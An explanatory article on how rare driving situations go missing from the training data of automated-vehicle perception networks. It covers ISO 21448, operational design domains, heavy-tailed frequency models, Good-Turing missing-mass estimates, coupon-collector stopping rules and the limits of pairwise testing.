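# Rare driving situations missing from training data: heavy-tailed operational design domains and the evaluation of neural networks

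## The problem and its terms

An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving itself. Its software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road, then uses that description to control steering, braking and acceleration. Deep neural networks, which learn from recorded examples rather than hand-written rules, now produce much of that description. The recordings contain many examples of common situations but few or no examples of a very large number of uncommon ones, some of which a fleet will encounter if it drives long enough. Developers therefore have to judge how safe a vehicle is in situations for which they have little or no data.

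Suppose that a vehicle approaches a sign that orders traffic to stop, and that no sign of its kind appeared in the images on which engineers trained its network. Odd stop signs do exist. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mentions one he has seen at naval air stations, where road traffic must yield to crossing jet fighters. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, use an unseen stop-mandating sign to illustrate the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, wrote this standard for hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics. For the sign, the model runs like this:

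1. The unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off the system's faulty reaction.
2. It activates a functional insufficiency, a weakness that the system already had. Here the network cannot generalise to the sign, because its training included nothing similar.
3. An output insufficiency follows: the network does not recognise the sign correctly.
4. The vehicle drives on. This is the hazardous behaviour, which ISO locates in the whole vehicle and not in the network.

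For harm to occur, another road user must also be in the way, and everyone involved must fail to control the event in time. Some errors by the network don't create a hazard at all. Abrecht and colleagues point out that if the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the vehicle still stops.

ISO divides functional insufficiencies into gaps in the specification and limits of performance, and the sign could be a case of either. If the developers never listed such signs among the things the vehicle must handle, the specification has a gap, and ISO gives uncommon road signs as an example. If they did list them and the network still fails, the problem is a limit of performance. The distinction matters because a developer can know that a sign exists and still have no pictures of it.

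The cause of the insufficiency also matters. An attacker's sticker on an ordinary stop sign can make a network miss the sign. The output insufficiency is the same, but its source is the sensitivity of networks to small changes in their input, so more pictures of unusual signs would not necessarily help. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) follows the chain for a pedestrian hidden from the vehicle by an obstacle. In that case, the specification omits hidden areas from the vehicle's model of the world, and the analysis ends with the requirement that the training set must contain labelled occluded areas.

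### The domain, the network and the data

Whether a developer is responsible for handling an unusual sign depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition, from SAE International's standard J3016, is the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one of its features, was specifically designed. These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The developer of a motorway system does not have to make it handle mountain roads, but an unusual sign on a motorway is inside the system's ODD, however rare such signs are.

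A perception network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. It takes in sensor data, such as the pixels of a camera image, and puts out a description, for instance a box around each pedestrian or a class for every pixel. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, set out the usual procedure. Engineers record N inputs *x*, attach to each the correct answer *y*, and adjust the parameters so that the network gives high probability to the correct answers. In symbols, they minimise

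−[log p(y₁ | x₁) + … + log p(y_N | x_N)].

Developers train a neural network on examples called training data. They set aside other examples as test data, to estimate how well the network will perform on inputs it was not trained on. The network learns correlations between pixels and labels, and has no separate concept of what a stop sign is for.

Much confusion comes from mixing up three distributions. The ODD distribution describes how often each situation occurs in the world, in terms a person would use, such as weather, road layout and who is crossing. The sensor data distribution describes how often each array of pixels or laser points reaches the network. One sign produces a different image at every distance and hour, and a new camera changes the images without changing the road. The third is the sample, the finite set of recordings that developers hold. They never have either full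 distribution, so they estimate from the sample, which may be systematically biased, for example because all the recordings were made in one region.

Traffic can also change after the training data is collected. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, for example, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on such data to generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

### Risk

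Safety engineers typically calculate risk by multiplying how often something happens (exposure) by how bad it is (severity). ISO similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A situation type is a class of driving situations that developers treat as one kind, such as "wheelchair user crossing at night". Suppose a vehicle always mishandles two situation types, one that occurs every 10,000 kilometres and does 1 unit of damage, and another that occurs every 10 million kilometres and does 1,000 units. Each adds 0.0001 units of expected damage per kilometre, so the second deserves as much attention as the first, although a test drive of 100,000 kilometres would probably not encounter it.

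In machine learning, "risk" means the average error over the training examples, which leaves out severity. The standard classification loss does not reflect that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a lorry. Exposure is included through the frequency of each kind of example in the data. Developers can account for severity by weighting dangerous examples more heavily or including more of them than occur on the road, but then the data no longer reflects how often each situation occurs.

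*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that, under ISO 21448, an analyst who counts low exposure to a scenario as a reduction of risk must allow for the statistical dependence between the scenario and the triggering condition. Rain, for example, brings out umbrellas that hide people's outlines and also puts drops on the camera. Multiplying the frequency of umbrellas by the frequency of drops on the camera, as if the two were independent, would underestimate how often the vehicle meets both.

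### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that connect them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers evaluate the risk explicitly and reduce it where necessary | No hazardous behaviour to correct |
| Unknown | Developers must show, by statistical testing, that the risk is low enough | No hazardous behaviour, but nobody has established this |

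The standard's diagram of these four areas can mislead because the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A small set of unknown scenarios may account for most of the risk or very little of it.

An unknown scenario can come from a factor that nobody has considered or from an unconsidered combination of familiar ones, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review. Koopman gives an example of such a combination. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker holds a pole with the same sign on it, the vehicle should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may well lack examples that distinguish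 these two situations.

The standard requires developers to demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient ...". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows ISO 26262 in defining residual risk as the risk that remains once the safety measures are in place. An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable level of this risk, for example one accident per a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. The recommended methods include exploring real roads for new scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles in the field, partly to check whether its estimate of the residual risk was right.

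It is much less clear how to get from this demand to a number for a particular network. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review whose title abbreviates the standard's subject, "safety of the intended functionality", counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but finds no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard suggests breaking down a quantitative criterion for the whole vehicle into verifiable performance for its components, but is vague about how to do this. That is a serious gap for anyone responsible for a perception network, which is one of several components. A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* may close the gap; its working-draft study began on 3 July 2026.

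### Unknown predictions for rare cases

Abrecht and colleagues call this problem "Unknown Predictions for Rare Cases in the Long Tail" and list it among fourteen safety concerns. The ODD distribution has a long tail, meaning many situation types that are individually rare but together too probable to ignore. The tail may also be heavy, with probabilities that fall more slowly than any exponential, so that even its far end matters. Ideally, developers would test the network's predictions on these rare cases specifically, but the data may contain too few of them or none, and the ODD is too complex and open for anyone to anticipate them all. ISO 21448 nevertheless requires developers to determine how much these cases contribute to the residual risk.

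The concern goes back to 2020, when Willers and colleagues, a Bosch team that included two of the later authors, called it "Unknown behavior in rare critical situations". They observed that capturing such situations by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours. They also saw two difficulties with deliberately collecting or staging rare cases for testing. Test results apply on the road only if the training data, the test data and the data met later are independent draws from the same distribution, and adding chosen cases to the test set breaks that condition. A separate test set of rare cases avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the cases, and people cannot easily tell in advance what is rare or critical for a network because that depends on pixels.

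The 2024 version defines a "case" more carefully. A case can be a driving situation, such as a junction with an odd sign, an unusual member of a familiar class, such as a rare form of car, or something as small as a changed patch of pixels within an image. A developer who has covered every situation on a list may therefore still have missed many cases at the level on which the network operates. Abrecht and colleagues add that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during the network's development. Other cases are inherently hard and perhaps beyond what a network can learn from a single type of sensor, such as a pedestrian almost entirely hidden from view.

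This argument concerns what developers cannot know. It does not measure the risk from rare driving situations, which could be large or small for a given vehicle and operational design domain.

### Rare, missing and difficult

A driving situation may be rare on the road, missing from the training data, or difficult for the network. None of these properties implies the others, though people often treat them as one.

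| Case | Rare on the road? | Missing from the data? | Difficult for the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar stop sign that the network reads correctly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A strange form of car of which the developers have many images | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| People in bright yellow, after training without rain or roadworks | No | Yes | Yes, in one early system |
| A pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked van | Not especially | Not necessarily | Yes, for a camera alone |

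Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones. Raincoats are common, which is why Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it, even if it is objectively common. His other examples include heavy parkas in summer and ice cream trucks in winter.

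The definition is useful because it describes something developers can check and change. The rarer a situation is on the road, the more driving it takes to meet it by chance. If a common situation is missing from the data, the cause is where and when the developers recorded, and they can go and record it. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for a separate quantity, the combined probability of all the situation types absent from the data.

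Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, something on which it had too little training. That seems too strong, because it assumes that enough data would prevent every error. The hidden pedestrian is a counterexample if Abrecht and colleagues are right that some cases cannot be learned from one sensor. Avoiding such a pedestrian may require a second type of sensor, or a vehicle that slows down where its view is blocked.

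## How rare driving situations go missing from data

A developer can fill some gaps in the data by recording in the rain, near roadworks or in another region. Other gaps arise by chance, because every recording is finite and many rare types of situation don't appear in it. The risk from these gaps depends on how encounters are spread across the types. If a few types account for almost every encounter, a modest amount of driving will show them all, but the missing types can still be common in total after a great deal of driving if very many types each contribute a little. Statisticians studying ciphers and butterflies developed methods for estimating the probability of encountering something not yet seen, but driving data often violate the assumptions of these methods.

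### Heavy tails and ranked frequencies

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls a random variable X heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

e^(sx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Pr(X > x) is the probability that X exceeds x. The condition must hold for every positive s, however small, so the tail must shrink more slowly than any exponential. An exponential tail, Pr(X > x) = e^(−λx), does not meet the condition, because e^(sx) Pr(X > x) goes to zero for any s smaller than λ. A power-law or Pareto tail, Pr(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α for x above some minimum x_min, meets it for every positive s.

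Suppose that a power-law tail with α = 1 and an exponential tail both give a 10% chance of exceeding 10. The power law then gives a 1% chance of exceeding 100 and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,000, while the exponential gives one chance in ten billion of exceeding 100. Under the power law, multiplying x by ten always divides the tail probability by the same factor. Wierman calls this property scale invariance, and it means that the curve has no natural cutoff beyond which values can be ignored.

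This definition needs a quantity that can be larger or smaller, such as wealth or rainfall. Situation types have no such order. A horse on a motorway is not further along any scale than a wheelchair user crossing at night. The usual solution is to rank the types by frequency, starting with the most common, and let X be the rank of the type met in a randomly chosen encounter. Zipf's law then gives the type at rank i the probability

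p_i = i^(−β) / ζ(β), with β above 1,

where ζ(β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The combined probability of all types beyond rank k is roughly proportional to k^(−(β−1)), which is a power law with α = β − 1.

The share of encounters that involve rare types depends heavily on the exponent β. At β = 2, the types beyond the hundredth account for about 0.6% of encounters. At β = 1.25, they account for about 27%, and those beyond the ten-thousandth for about 9%. According to *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper on how networks improve with more data, the infinitely many rare patterns together keep a significant share of the probability as the exponent approaches 1.

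A finite list of types cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because no rank exceeds the length of the list. When engineers call such a list heavy-tailed, they mean that the power law holds as far down the ranking as a fleet could plausibly reach, although a long tail does not require a power law.

### Evidence from driving data

Driving data are spread unevenly across situations. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) divided simulated test drives into 113,767 segments and sorted them into classes. In one of their classifications, 15 of the 175 classes that appeared contained 85,120 segments, about three-quarters of the total. Because the traffic was simulated, these frequencies partly reflect the simulator's settings.

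*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses a similarly shaped distribution from real roads, which another team had derived from data collected by the US Department of Transportation. One scenario type is very common, and the rarest makes up 0.19% of scenarios. That team defined only six types by hand and assigned all the data to them, so nobody could have discovered a seventh.

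Larger collections have the same limitation. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a set of 180,000 driving scenes from 15 sources and a rarity score for each element e of a scene:

r(e) = log[(N + α) / (n_e + α)].

N is the number of images, n_e is the number that contain the element, and α is a small positive constant. The constant keeps the score finite for an element that appears in no image, but that score then depends on the choice of α. Developers can use such a score to find rare scenes in their data, but not to count the scenes missing from it.

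The best-known account of the problem is the "curse of rarity", which Liu and Feng (2022) proposed in a preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They argued that safety-critical events are so improbable, in an environment with so many variables, that most of the available data contain very little information about them. The curse gets worse as vehicles improve, because a safer vehicle produces fewer events to learn from. In the preprint, they also complained that people discussed a "long-tail challenge" without rigorously defining it or analyzing its properties. In the version that *Nature Communications* published, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they argue that the shape of the distribution "is not essential to the issue at hand".

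A fleet will drive about a million miles to encounter an event that happens once in a million miles, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The distribution's shape does affect the total risk from types of event the fleet has not encountered, because it determines how many of those types there are.

Liu and Feng say that imbalance ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one, whereas existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. For the larger figure, they cite Kalra and Paddock's study of how many miles of driving are needed to demonstrate a vehicle's reliability. The figure therefore seems to reflect how rare crashes are per mile rather than a count of labelled objects in a driving dataset.

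Neither Liu and Feng nor Hauer and colleagues report a measured tail exponent for hazardous situations, so on their evidence any particular value of β for driving hazards is a modelling assumption. *Effective Frontiers* argues indirectly for power laws in data generally, because networks keep improving gradually as they get more data, whereas exponentially decaying frequencies would make learning level off almost at once. This argument doesn't give a value of β for hazards on a given set of roads. Measuring β directly would be difficult because it depends on the frequencies of the situation types with the fewest examples.

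Class imbalance alone does not show that driving data has a heavy tail of many different rare situations. A ratio of a million ordinary frames to one crash frame could come from a single rare type of situation, which a developer could stage on a test track. A falling curve of class counts is also weak evidence, because any set of unequal counts produces one when sorted from largest to smallest. A table of class counts also leaves out any class that nobody thought to label.

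Nor does imbalance show how much the rare classes add to a model's average error. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), which uses web videos to study navigation through cities, writes the average risk of a model f as

R(f) = Σ p(z) · r_f(z),

where p(z) is the frequency of pattern z and r_f(z) is the model's average error on it. A rare pattern adds little to this sum even if the model handles it badly. A hundred thousand rare patterns can add a lot, and most of them may be absent from the data used to estimate the sum.

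### The probability of what nobody has seen

Suppose that a situation type has probability p in each encounter, and that encounters are independent draws from the same distribution. The type is absent from one draw with probability 1 − p, and from n draws with probability

(1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small.

A type of situation that makes up one encounter in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 encounters and a 5% chance of being absent from 30,000.

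To get the expected value of M_n, the missing mass after n draws, multiply each type's probability by its chance of being absent, and add up the results:

E[M_n] = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

This is also the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet in the data. A type contributes most to the sum when its probability is about 1/n. Much more common types have almost certainly appeared already, and much rarer types each add little. The total therefore depends on how many types have probabilities around 1/n or below.

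Under Zipf's law, a type's probability falls to about 1/n at a rank of roughly n^(1/β). Most types up to that rank appear in n draws, so the number of distinct types seen grows as n^(1/β). *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) uses this result under its usual name, Heaps' law. The number of types seen rises only when a draw produces a new one, so the slope of its growth curve is the missing mass, which falls in proportion to n^(−(β−1)/β). Cutting the missing mass tenfold therefore takes 10^(β/(β−1)) times as much data.

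| β | Missing mass falls as | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much |

A developer who has driven 1 million miles would have to drive 100 million in the first case and 100 billion in the last.

The missing mass falls much faster with data when the tail is lighter. If each type were half as probable as the one ranked before it, ten times the data would cut the missing mass tenfold. With a fixed number of equally probable types, it would fall exponentially as the data grew. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast between uniform and Zipf distributions for the share of situations a learner has not mastered. It warns that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" means little without saying what the curve is a function of.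 This matters here too, because frequencies that fall exponentially with rank give a missing mass that falls only as 1/n.

Developers do not know the probabilities p_i, so they cannot calculate the missing mass from these formulas. They can estimate it by a simple trick. Take the n encounters, hide one, and check whether its type appears among the others. If it does not, the hidden encounter would have been a surprise. That happens only when its type appears exactly once in the data. After hiding every encounter in turn, the share of surprises is

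N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to the work of Good and Turing on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

A Good-Turing estimate gives only the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen types. The same paper distinguishes this from the probability of each unseen event, which needs other methods. An estimate of 1% could mean that one absent type makes up 1% of encounters, or that 10,000 absent types each make up one encounter in a million, and a developer would look for these in very different ways. The estimate also leaves out severity, so it does not measure risk on its own.

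A related method predicts how many new types further collection will bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies and found 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. Good and Toulmin's formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …

For Corbet's full list, the formula gives 75 new species from the same amount of trapping again. A fleet operator could apply it to situation types to forecast how many new ones another year of similar driving would reveal. The forecast becomes unstable when there is more new data than original data, because the formula multiplies the i-th count by t^i, where t is the ratio of new data to original data. The estimator in the 2015 paper damps the later terms, which extends the useful range to about log n times the original sample size n.

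### Two domains with the same hazard rate

A developer who looks only at the hazard rate cannot tell apart two operational design domains with very different numbers of hazard types. For example, domain A might have 10 types of hazard, each of which a vehicle meets once per million miles, while domain B has 100,000 types, each of which it meets once per 10 billion miles. In both domains, the vehicle meets one hazard per 100,000 miles.

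After 10 million miles, the developer expects about 100 encounters with hazards in each domain. In A, each type should have occurred about 10 times. The chance that a given type is still absent is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so all 10 have almost certainly appeared. In B, the expected number of encounters with any one type is 0.001, so about 100 types have appeared, or 0.1% of the total.

| After 10 million miles | Domain A | Domain B |
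|---|---|---|
| Encounters with hazards | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types seen | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 of 100,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | Almost always none | Almost all of those seen |
| Good-Turing estimate | About 0 | About 1 |
| Share of hazards from types not yet seen | Close to 0 | 99.9% |

If engineers fixed every type of hazard they had seen, they would remove nearly all the hazards in A but only 0.1% of those in B. They would have to drive about 23 billion miles to cut B's missing mass tenfold.

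The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes the two domains even when the number of types is unknown, and would often do so well before 100 encounters. After 20 encounters, or about 2 million miles, the expected number of types seen exactly once is about 3 in A and 20 in B, which gives estimates of about 0.14 and 1.

We can't tell how large B is from seeing about 100 different hazards in 100 encounters, because a domain with 10 million types would produce the same result. The first evidence of B's size comes when a type repeats. If B is 100,000, there is an even chance of a repeat within about 370 encounters, or 37 million miles. If B is 10 million, reaching an even chance takes about 370 million miles.

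A Good-Turing estimate of zero in A also needs care, because the estimate can change only in steps of 1/n. A hazard type that makes up one encounter in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from the first 100. In this example, that type would occur once per 100 million miles. Liu and Feng's preprint gives about the same distance per fatal event for human drivers. If the missed hazard were always fatal, it alone could cause as many fatal events as a safety target set at the human rate allows, even though the estimate was zero.

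### When to stop collecting

Hauer and colleagues address the practical question of when a developer can stop looking for new scenario types. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many random football pictures someone must collect to complete the set. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the recorded driving into scenario types and calculate the frequency of each.
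2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p_new, and scale down the other frequencies to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws S by which a chosen share τ of the simulations had completed the set.
5. Stop collecting if the real data contain more than S samples and no further type has appeared.

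In one of their examples, the developer has 50,000 samples from motorway driving, sorted into 45 types. With τ = 0.99 and p_new = 0.0001, S is 46,561, so collection can stop. With p_new = 0.00001, S is 512,982, so collection must continue. The example is fictional, as are three of the four distributions they tested.

If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the simulation adds little to the formula for one absent type. Setting e^(−S·p_new) equal to 1 − τ gives

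S ≈ ln[1/(1 − τ)] / p_new,

which is 46,052 for the first case above. Most of their results agree closely with this formula. For the two motorway distributions at p_new = 0.00001, their results are about 11% higher, without an explanation. The known types cannot account for the excess, because they are common enough to appear long before the hypothetical one.

Simulation becomes useful when some known types are also rare. One of the city distributions contains 15 types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. At τ = 0.95 and p_new = 0.001, it requires 46,007 samples, compared with about 3,000 for the others.

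Hauer and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from the motorway example. They say there is a 99% probability that no type with a probability of 0.0001 or more remains undiscovered. The calculation shows only that such a type, if it existed, would have had about a 99% chance of appearing. It also sets no upper limit on the combined probability of many rarer types, which was the problem in domain B.

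A developer can use the same formula to put an upper limit on that total. The developer first fixes the list of types, then collects S fresh samples. If the missing mass is M, the chance that none of the fresh samples belongs to a new type is (1 − M)^S. If 300 fresh encounters include no new type, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the missing mass is at most about 1%. In domain A, this would take 30 million miles after the 10 types had been found. In domain B, the attempt would fail because the first fresh encounter would almost certainly be of a new type.

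Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the coupon-collector rule to real traffic. They split highD, a public set of drone recordings from German motorways, into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles. A neural network then grouped similar scenarios into categories. The researchers chose how many categories were available and repeated the calculation with 64, 128 and 256. When 256 were available, the network used 253.

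| Categories used | Samples needed at p_new = 0.001 | Samples needed at p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

These figures are for τ = 0.95. The training and test sets together contained 14,058 scenarios. At p_new = 0.001, that is more than enough if the traffic is divided into 64 categories, but less than half of what the rule requires if the same traffic is divided into 128.

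These results seem compatible with the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter, although Roßberg and colleagues say they contradict it. In both studies, the rarest type determines how long collection takes, and dividing the traffic more finely creates rarer types. That also explains why the number of types makes so little difference at p_new = 0.00001, where the hypothetical type is the rarest.

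Two features of the study limit what its numbers can show about motorways. The researchers balanced the data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping about equally common, so the category frequencies differ from those on real motorways. They also ran 100,000 simulations when their formula required trillions, and therefore call the results approximate. This shortfall is probably the lesser concern, because Hauer and colleagues wanted an error below 1% of the mean, whereas the later calculation seems to have treated 0.01 as an absolute error in the number of samples, which requires vastly more runs.

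Other work checks coverage against a description of the domain. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) asked in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* how to tell whether enough field data had been collected. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) asked in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Roßberg and colleagues explain that these methods describe scenarios with tags and estimate how well the data cover the resulting distribution. Experts must choose the tags, and the methods miss any scenario for which they provided no tag. The methods can show that a developer has no recordings of snow at roundabouts, but they don't estimate the missing mass.

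### Where the assumptions fail

Both Good-Turing and the coupon-collector rule assume independent draws, but driving data arrive in sequences, and consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. Suppose a developer in domain B records each of 100 hazards as 10 frames and counts every frame as a draw. No hazard type then appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls from about 1 to 0, and B looks as well explored as A. To avoid this error, the developer has to count each encounter as one draw.

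Even separate encounters may be related, because vehicles repeat routes and roadworks can last for months. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) analyses a model in which a learner's excess error is proportional to the missing mass, which is the probability of unseen types. In that model, duplicates and examples with nearly the same meaning reduce the effective sample size. A developer who uses the raw count of examples would overestimate how far the missing mass has fallen.

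The draws must also come from the domain where the vehicle will operate. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. A Good-Turing estimate based on flat-country data could be badly wrong for a fleet that later drives in the Alps, even if it is accurate for flat country. Estimates based on recordings that predate a change in traffic have the same problem.

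Abrecht and colleagues consider even approximately independent sampling very difficult for distributions as complex as those of driving situations, particularly in their tails. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by counting carefully.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one type. If the developer treats every hazard as the single type "something unusual in the road", no type in domain B is seen exactly once, and the estimate is 0. If the exact position of every object defines a type, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 1, even for domain A. The choice of classification also mattered in a study by Schallau and colleagues, where simulated drives covered over 90% of the relevant classes in a classification centred on pedestrians but only 26% in the full classification.

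Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, examine the effect with Good-Turing ideas, though on data from wearable motion sensors rather than vehicles. They generalise the missing mass to the combined probability of all types seen fewer than τ times (a different τ from the one in the coupon-collector rule):

B_n(τ) = Σ P(x) · 1{N_n(x) < τ}.

N_n(x) is the number of times type x appears in n observations, and the last factor is 1 when N_n(x) is below τ and 0 otherwise. When τ = 1, the expression equals the ordinary missing mass. A higher threshold is useful for neural networks, which may need many examples of a type before they handle it reliably.

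Pal and colleagues first sorted their recordings into 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 observed types, and then adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated probability of types with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With a still finer division, they estimate that types seen fewer than five times account for about 95% of the probability.

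The direction of this result is convincing, but the 95% figure is less so. Pal and colleagues substitute each type's observed frequency for its true probability. A type that never appeared therefore gets a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the method always returns zero, however much is missing. The recordings also came from two people and were cut into five-second windows that started every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their data.

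For driving, a sensible type groups situations that developers could deal with together. Two unusual stop signs belong to the same type if training on examples of one teaches the network to recognise the other. Otherwise, counting them as one type makes the data look more complete than they are. The right division therefore depends partly on how the network generalises, which developers can only guess if they write the catalogue before training.

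Finally, a person or a program has to notice that an encounter is new. If a network labels an electric scooter rider as a pedestrian, and the developer builds the catalogue from the network's output, the rider becomes one more example of a very common type. Suppose this happens to 90 of the 100 hazards in domain B. The log then contains about 10 types seen exactly once among 100 encounters, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.1, when the true value is close to 1.

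*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls this kind of ignorance ontological uncertainty, meaning that the model lacks some relevant aspect of the world and its users do not know that anything is missing. In the paper's example, astronomers assume a universe with two planets, and all their observations so far fit that assumption. The paper concludes that this uncertainty can never be completely disregarded for autonomous systems in an open environment.

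Developers can still look for mislabelled encounters by asking people to review a random sample of recordings, including those that the software classified as ordinary. If the reviewers find scooter riders labelled as pedestrians, the developers can correct the counts and recalculate the estimate. Reviewers will miss some cases too, especially if the labelling instructions have no category for them.

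## Why rare situations cannot all be listed in advance

Nobody has produced a complete list of the situations a vehicle might meet on ordinary public roads, and there are good reasons to think nobody can. With such a list in their labelling instructions, reviewers would miss fewer unusual encounters, and developers could go out and record each situation instead of waiting to come across it. Engineers disagree about how much the lack of a list matters, though, and two of them argue that the right tools can enumerate the long tail.

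### The limits of an ODD description

A description of an operational design domain (ODD) cannot include every detail. Abrecht and colleagues use a single intersection as an example. The software that plans the vehicle's path may need only a description of the lanes, traffic lights, signs and road users. For a neural network that processes camera images, the description must also cover the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and an engineer could break each of these down further. They conclude that an ODD description can only be a coarse approximation, and that it is practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world. They therefore suggest using the description to decide where and when to record data, and relying on real roads to supply the details that nobody specified. Test tracks and simulators are less useful for this because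 they contain mostly what people chose to put in them.

Which features of the environment are relevant also depends on the vehicle. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, point out that metal structures may matter for a vehicle with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant unless the vehicle has a sensor that responds to it. A list that is adequate for one vehicle can therefore have gaps for another, or for the same vehicle once it has a new sensor.

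The boundary of the ODD is also unclear. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, no known method defines an ODD completely. If a system fails after another driver does something very strange, its developers may be unable to say whether it was still inside its ODD.

### Ordinary things in new combinations

A list of objects would not be enough. Koopman shows this with the example of a pedestrian and a construction worker who each have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The essential difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Bright clothing and visible roadworks are useful clues, but the roadworks may be round the corner. He gives similar examples from outside schools. A vehicle must stay where it is if someone holds out a stop paddle, but it should disregard the same paddle hanging at the person's side. It should also treat a student with a stop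 sign printed on a T-shirt as a pedestrian.

Software testers often keep the number of combinations manageable with pairwise testing. They choose tests so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. For Koopman's example, three attributes with two values each give eight combinations, and four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Sign | Pole | Person |
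|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Fixed | Hand on the pole |
| 2 | Stop | Loose | Nobody |
| 3 | Slow | Fixed | Nobody |
| 4 | Slow | Loose | Hand on the pole |

These tests include a stop sign on a loose pole, a person holding a loose pole, and a person touching a pole with a stop sign. They do not include the construction worker the vehicle has to wait for, who is holding a loose pole with a stop sign on it. A developer could report complete pairwise coverage without testing that case.

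A fixed set of tests covers a rapidly shrinking share of the possible combinations as each combination includes more attributes. Suppose that an operational design domain has six attributes, such as weather, light, road layout, road surface, traffic density and the nearest road user, each with five possible values. There are 15 ways to choose two attributes and 25 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 375 pairs. Each test contains 15 of these pairs, so 25 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The same 25 tests cover only a fifth of the 2,500 three-way combinations and 0.16% of the 15,625 (5⁶) combinations of all six attributes.

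| Attributes with five values each | Pairs of values | Three-way combinations | Complete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 375 | 2,500 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 1,125 | 15,000 | About 9.8 million |
| 20 | 4,750 | 142,500 | About 95 trillion |

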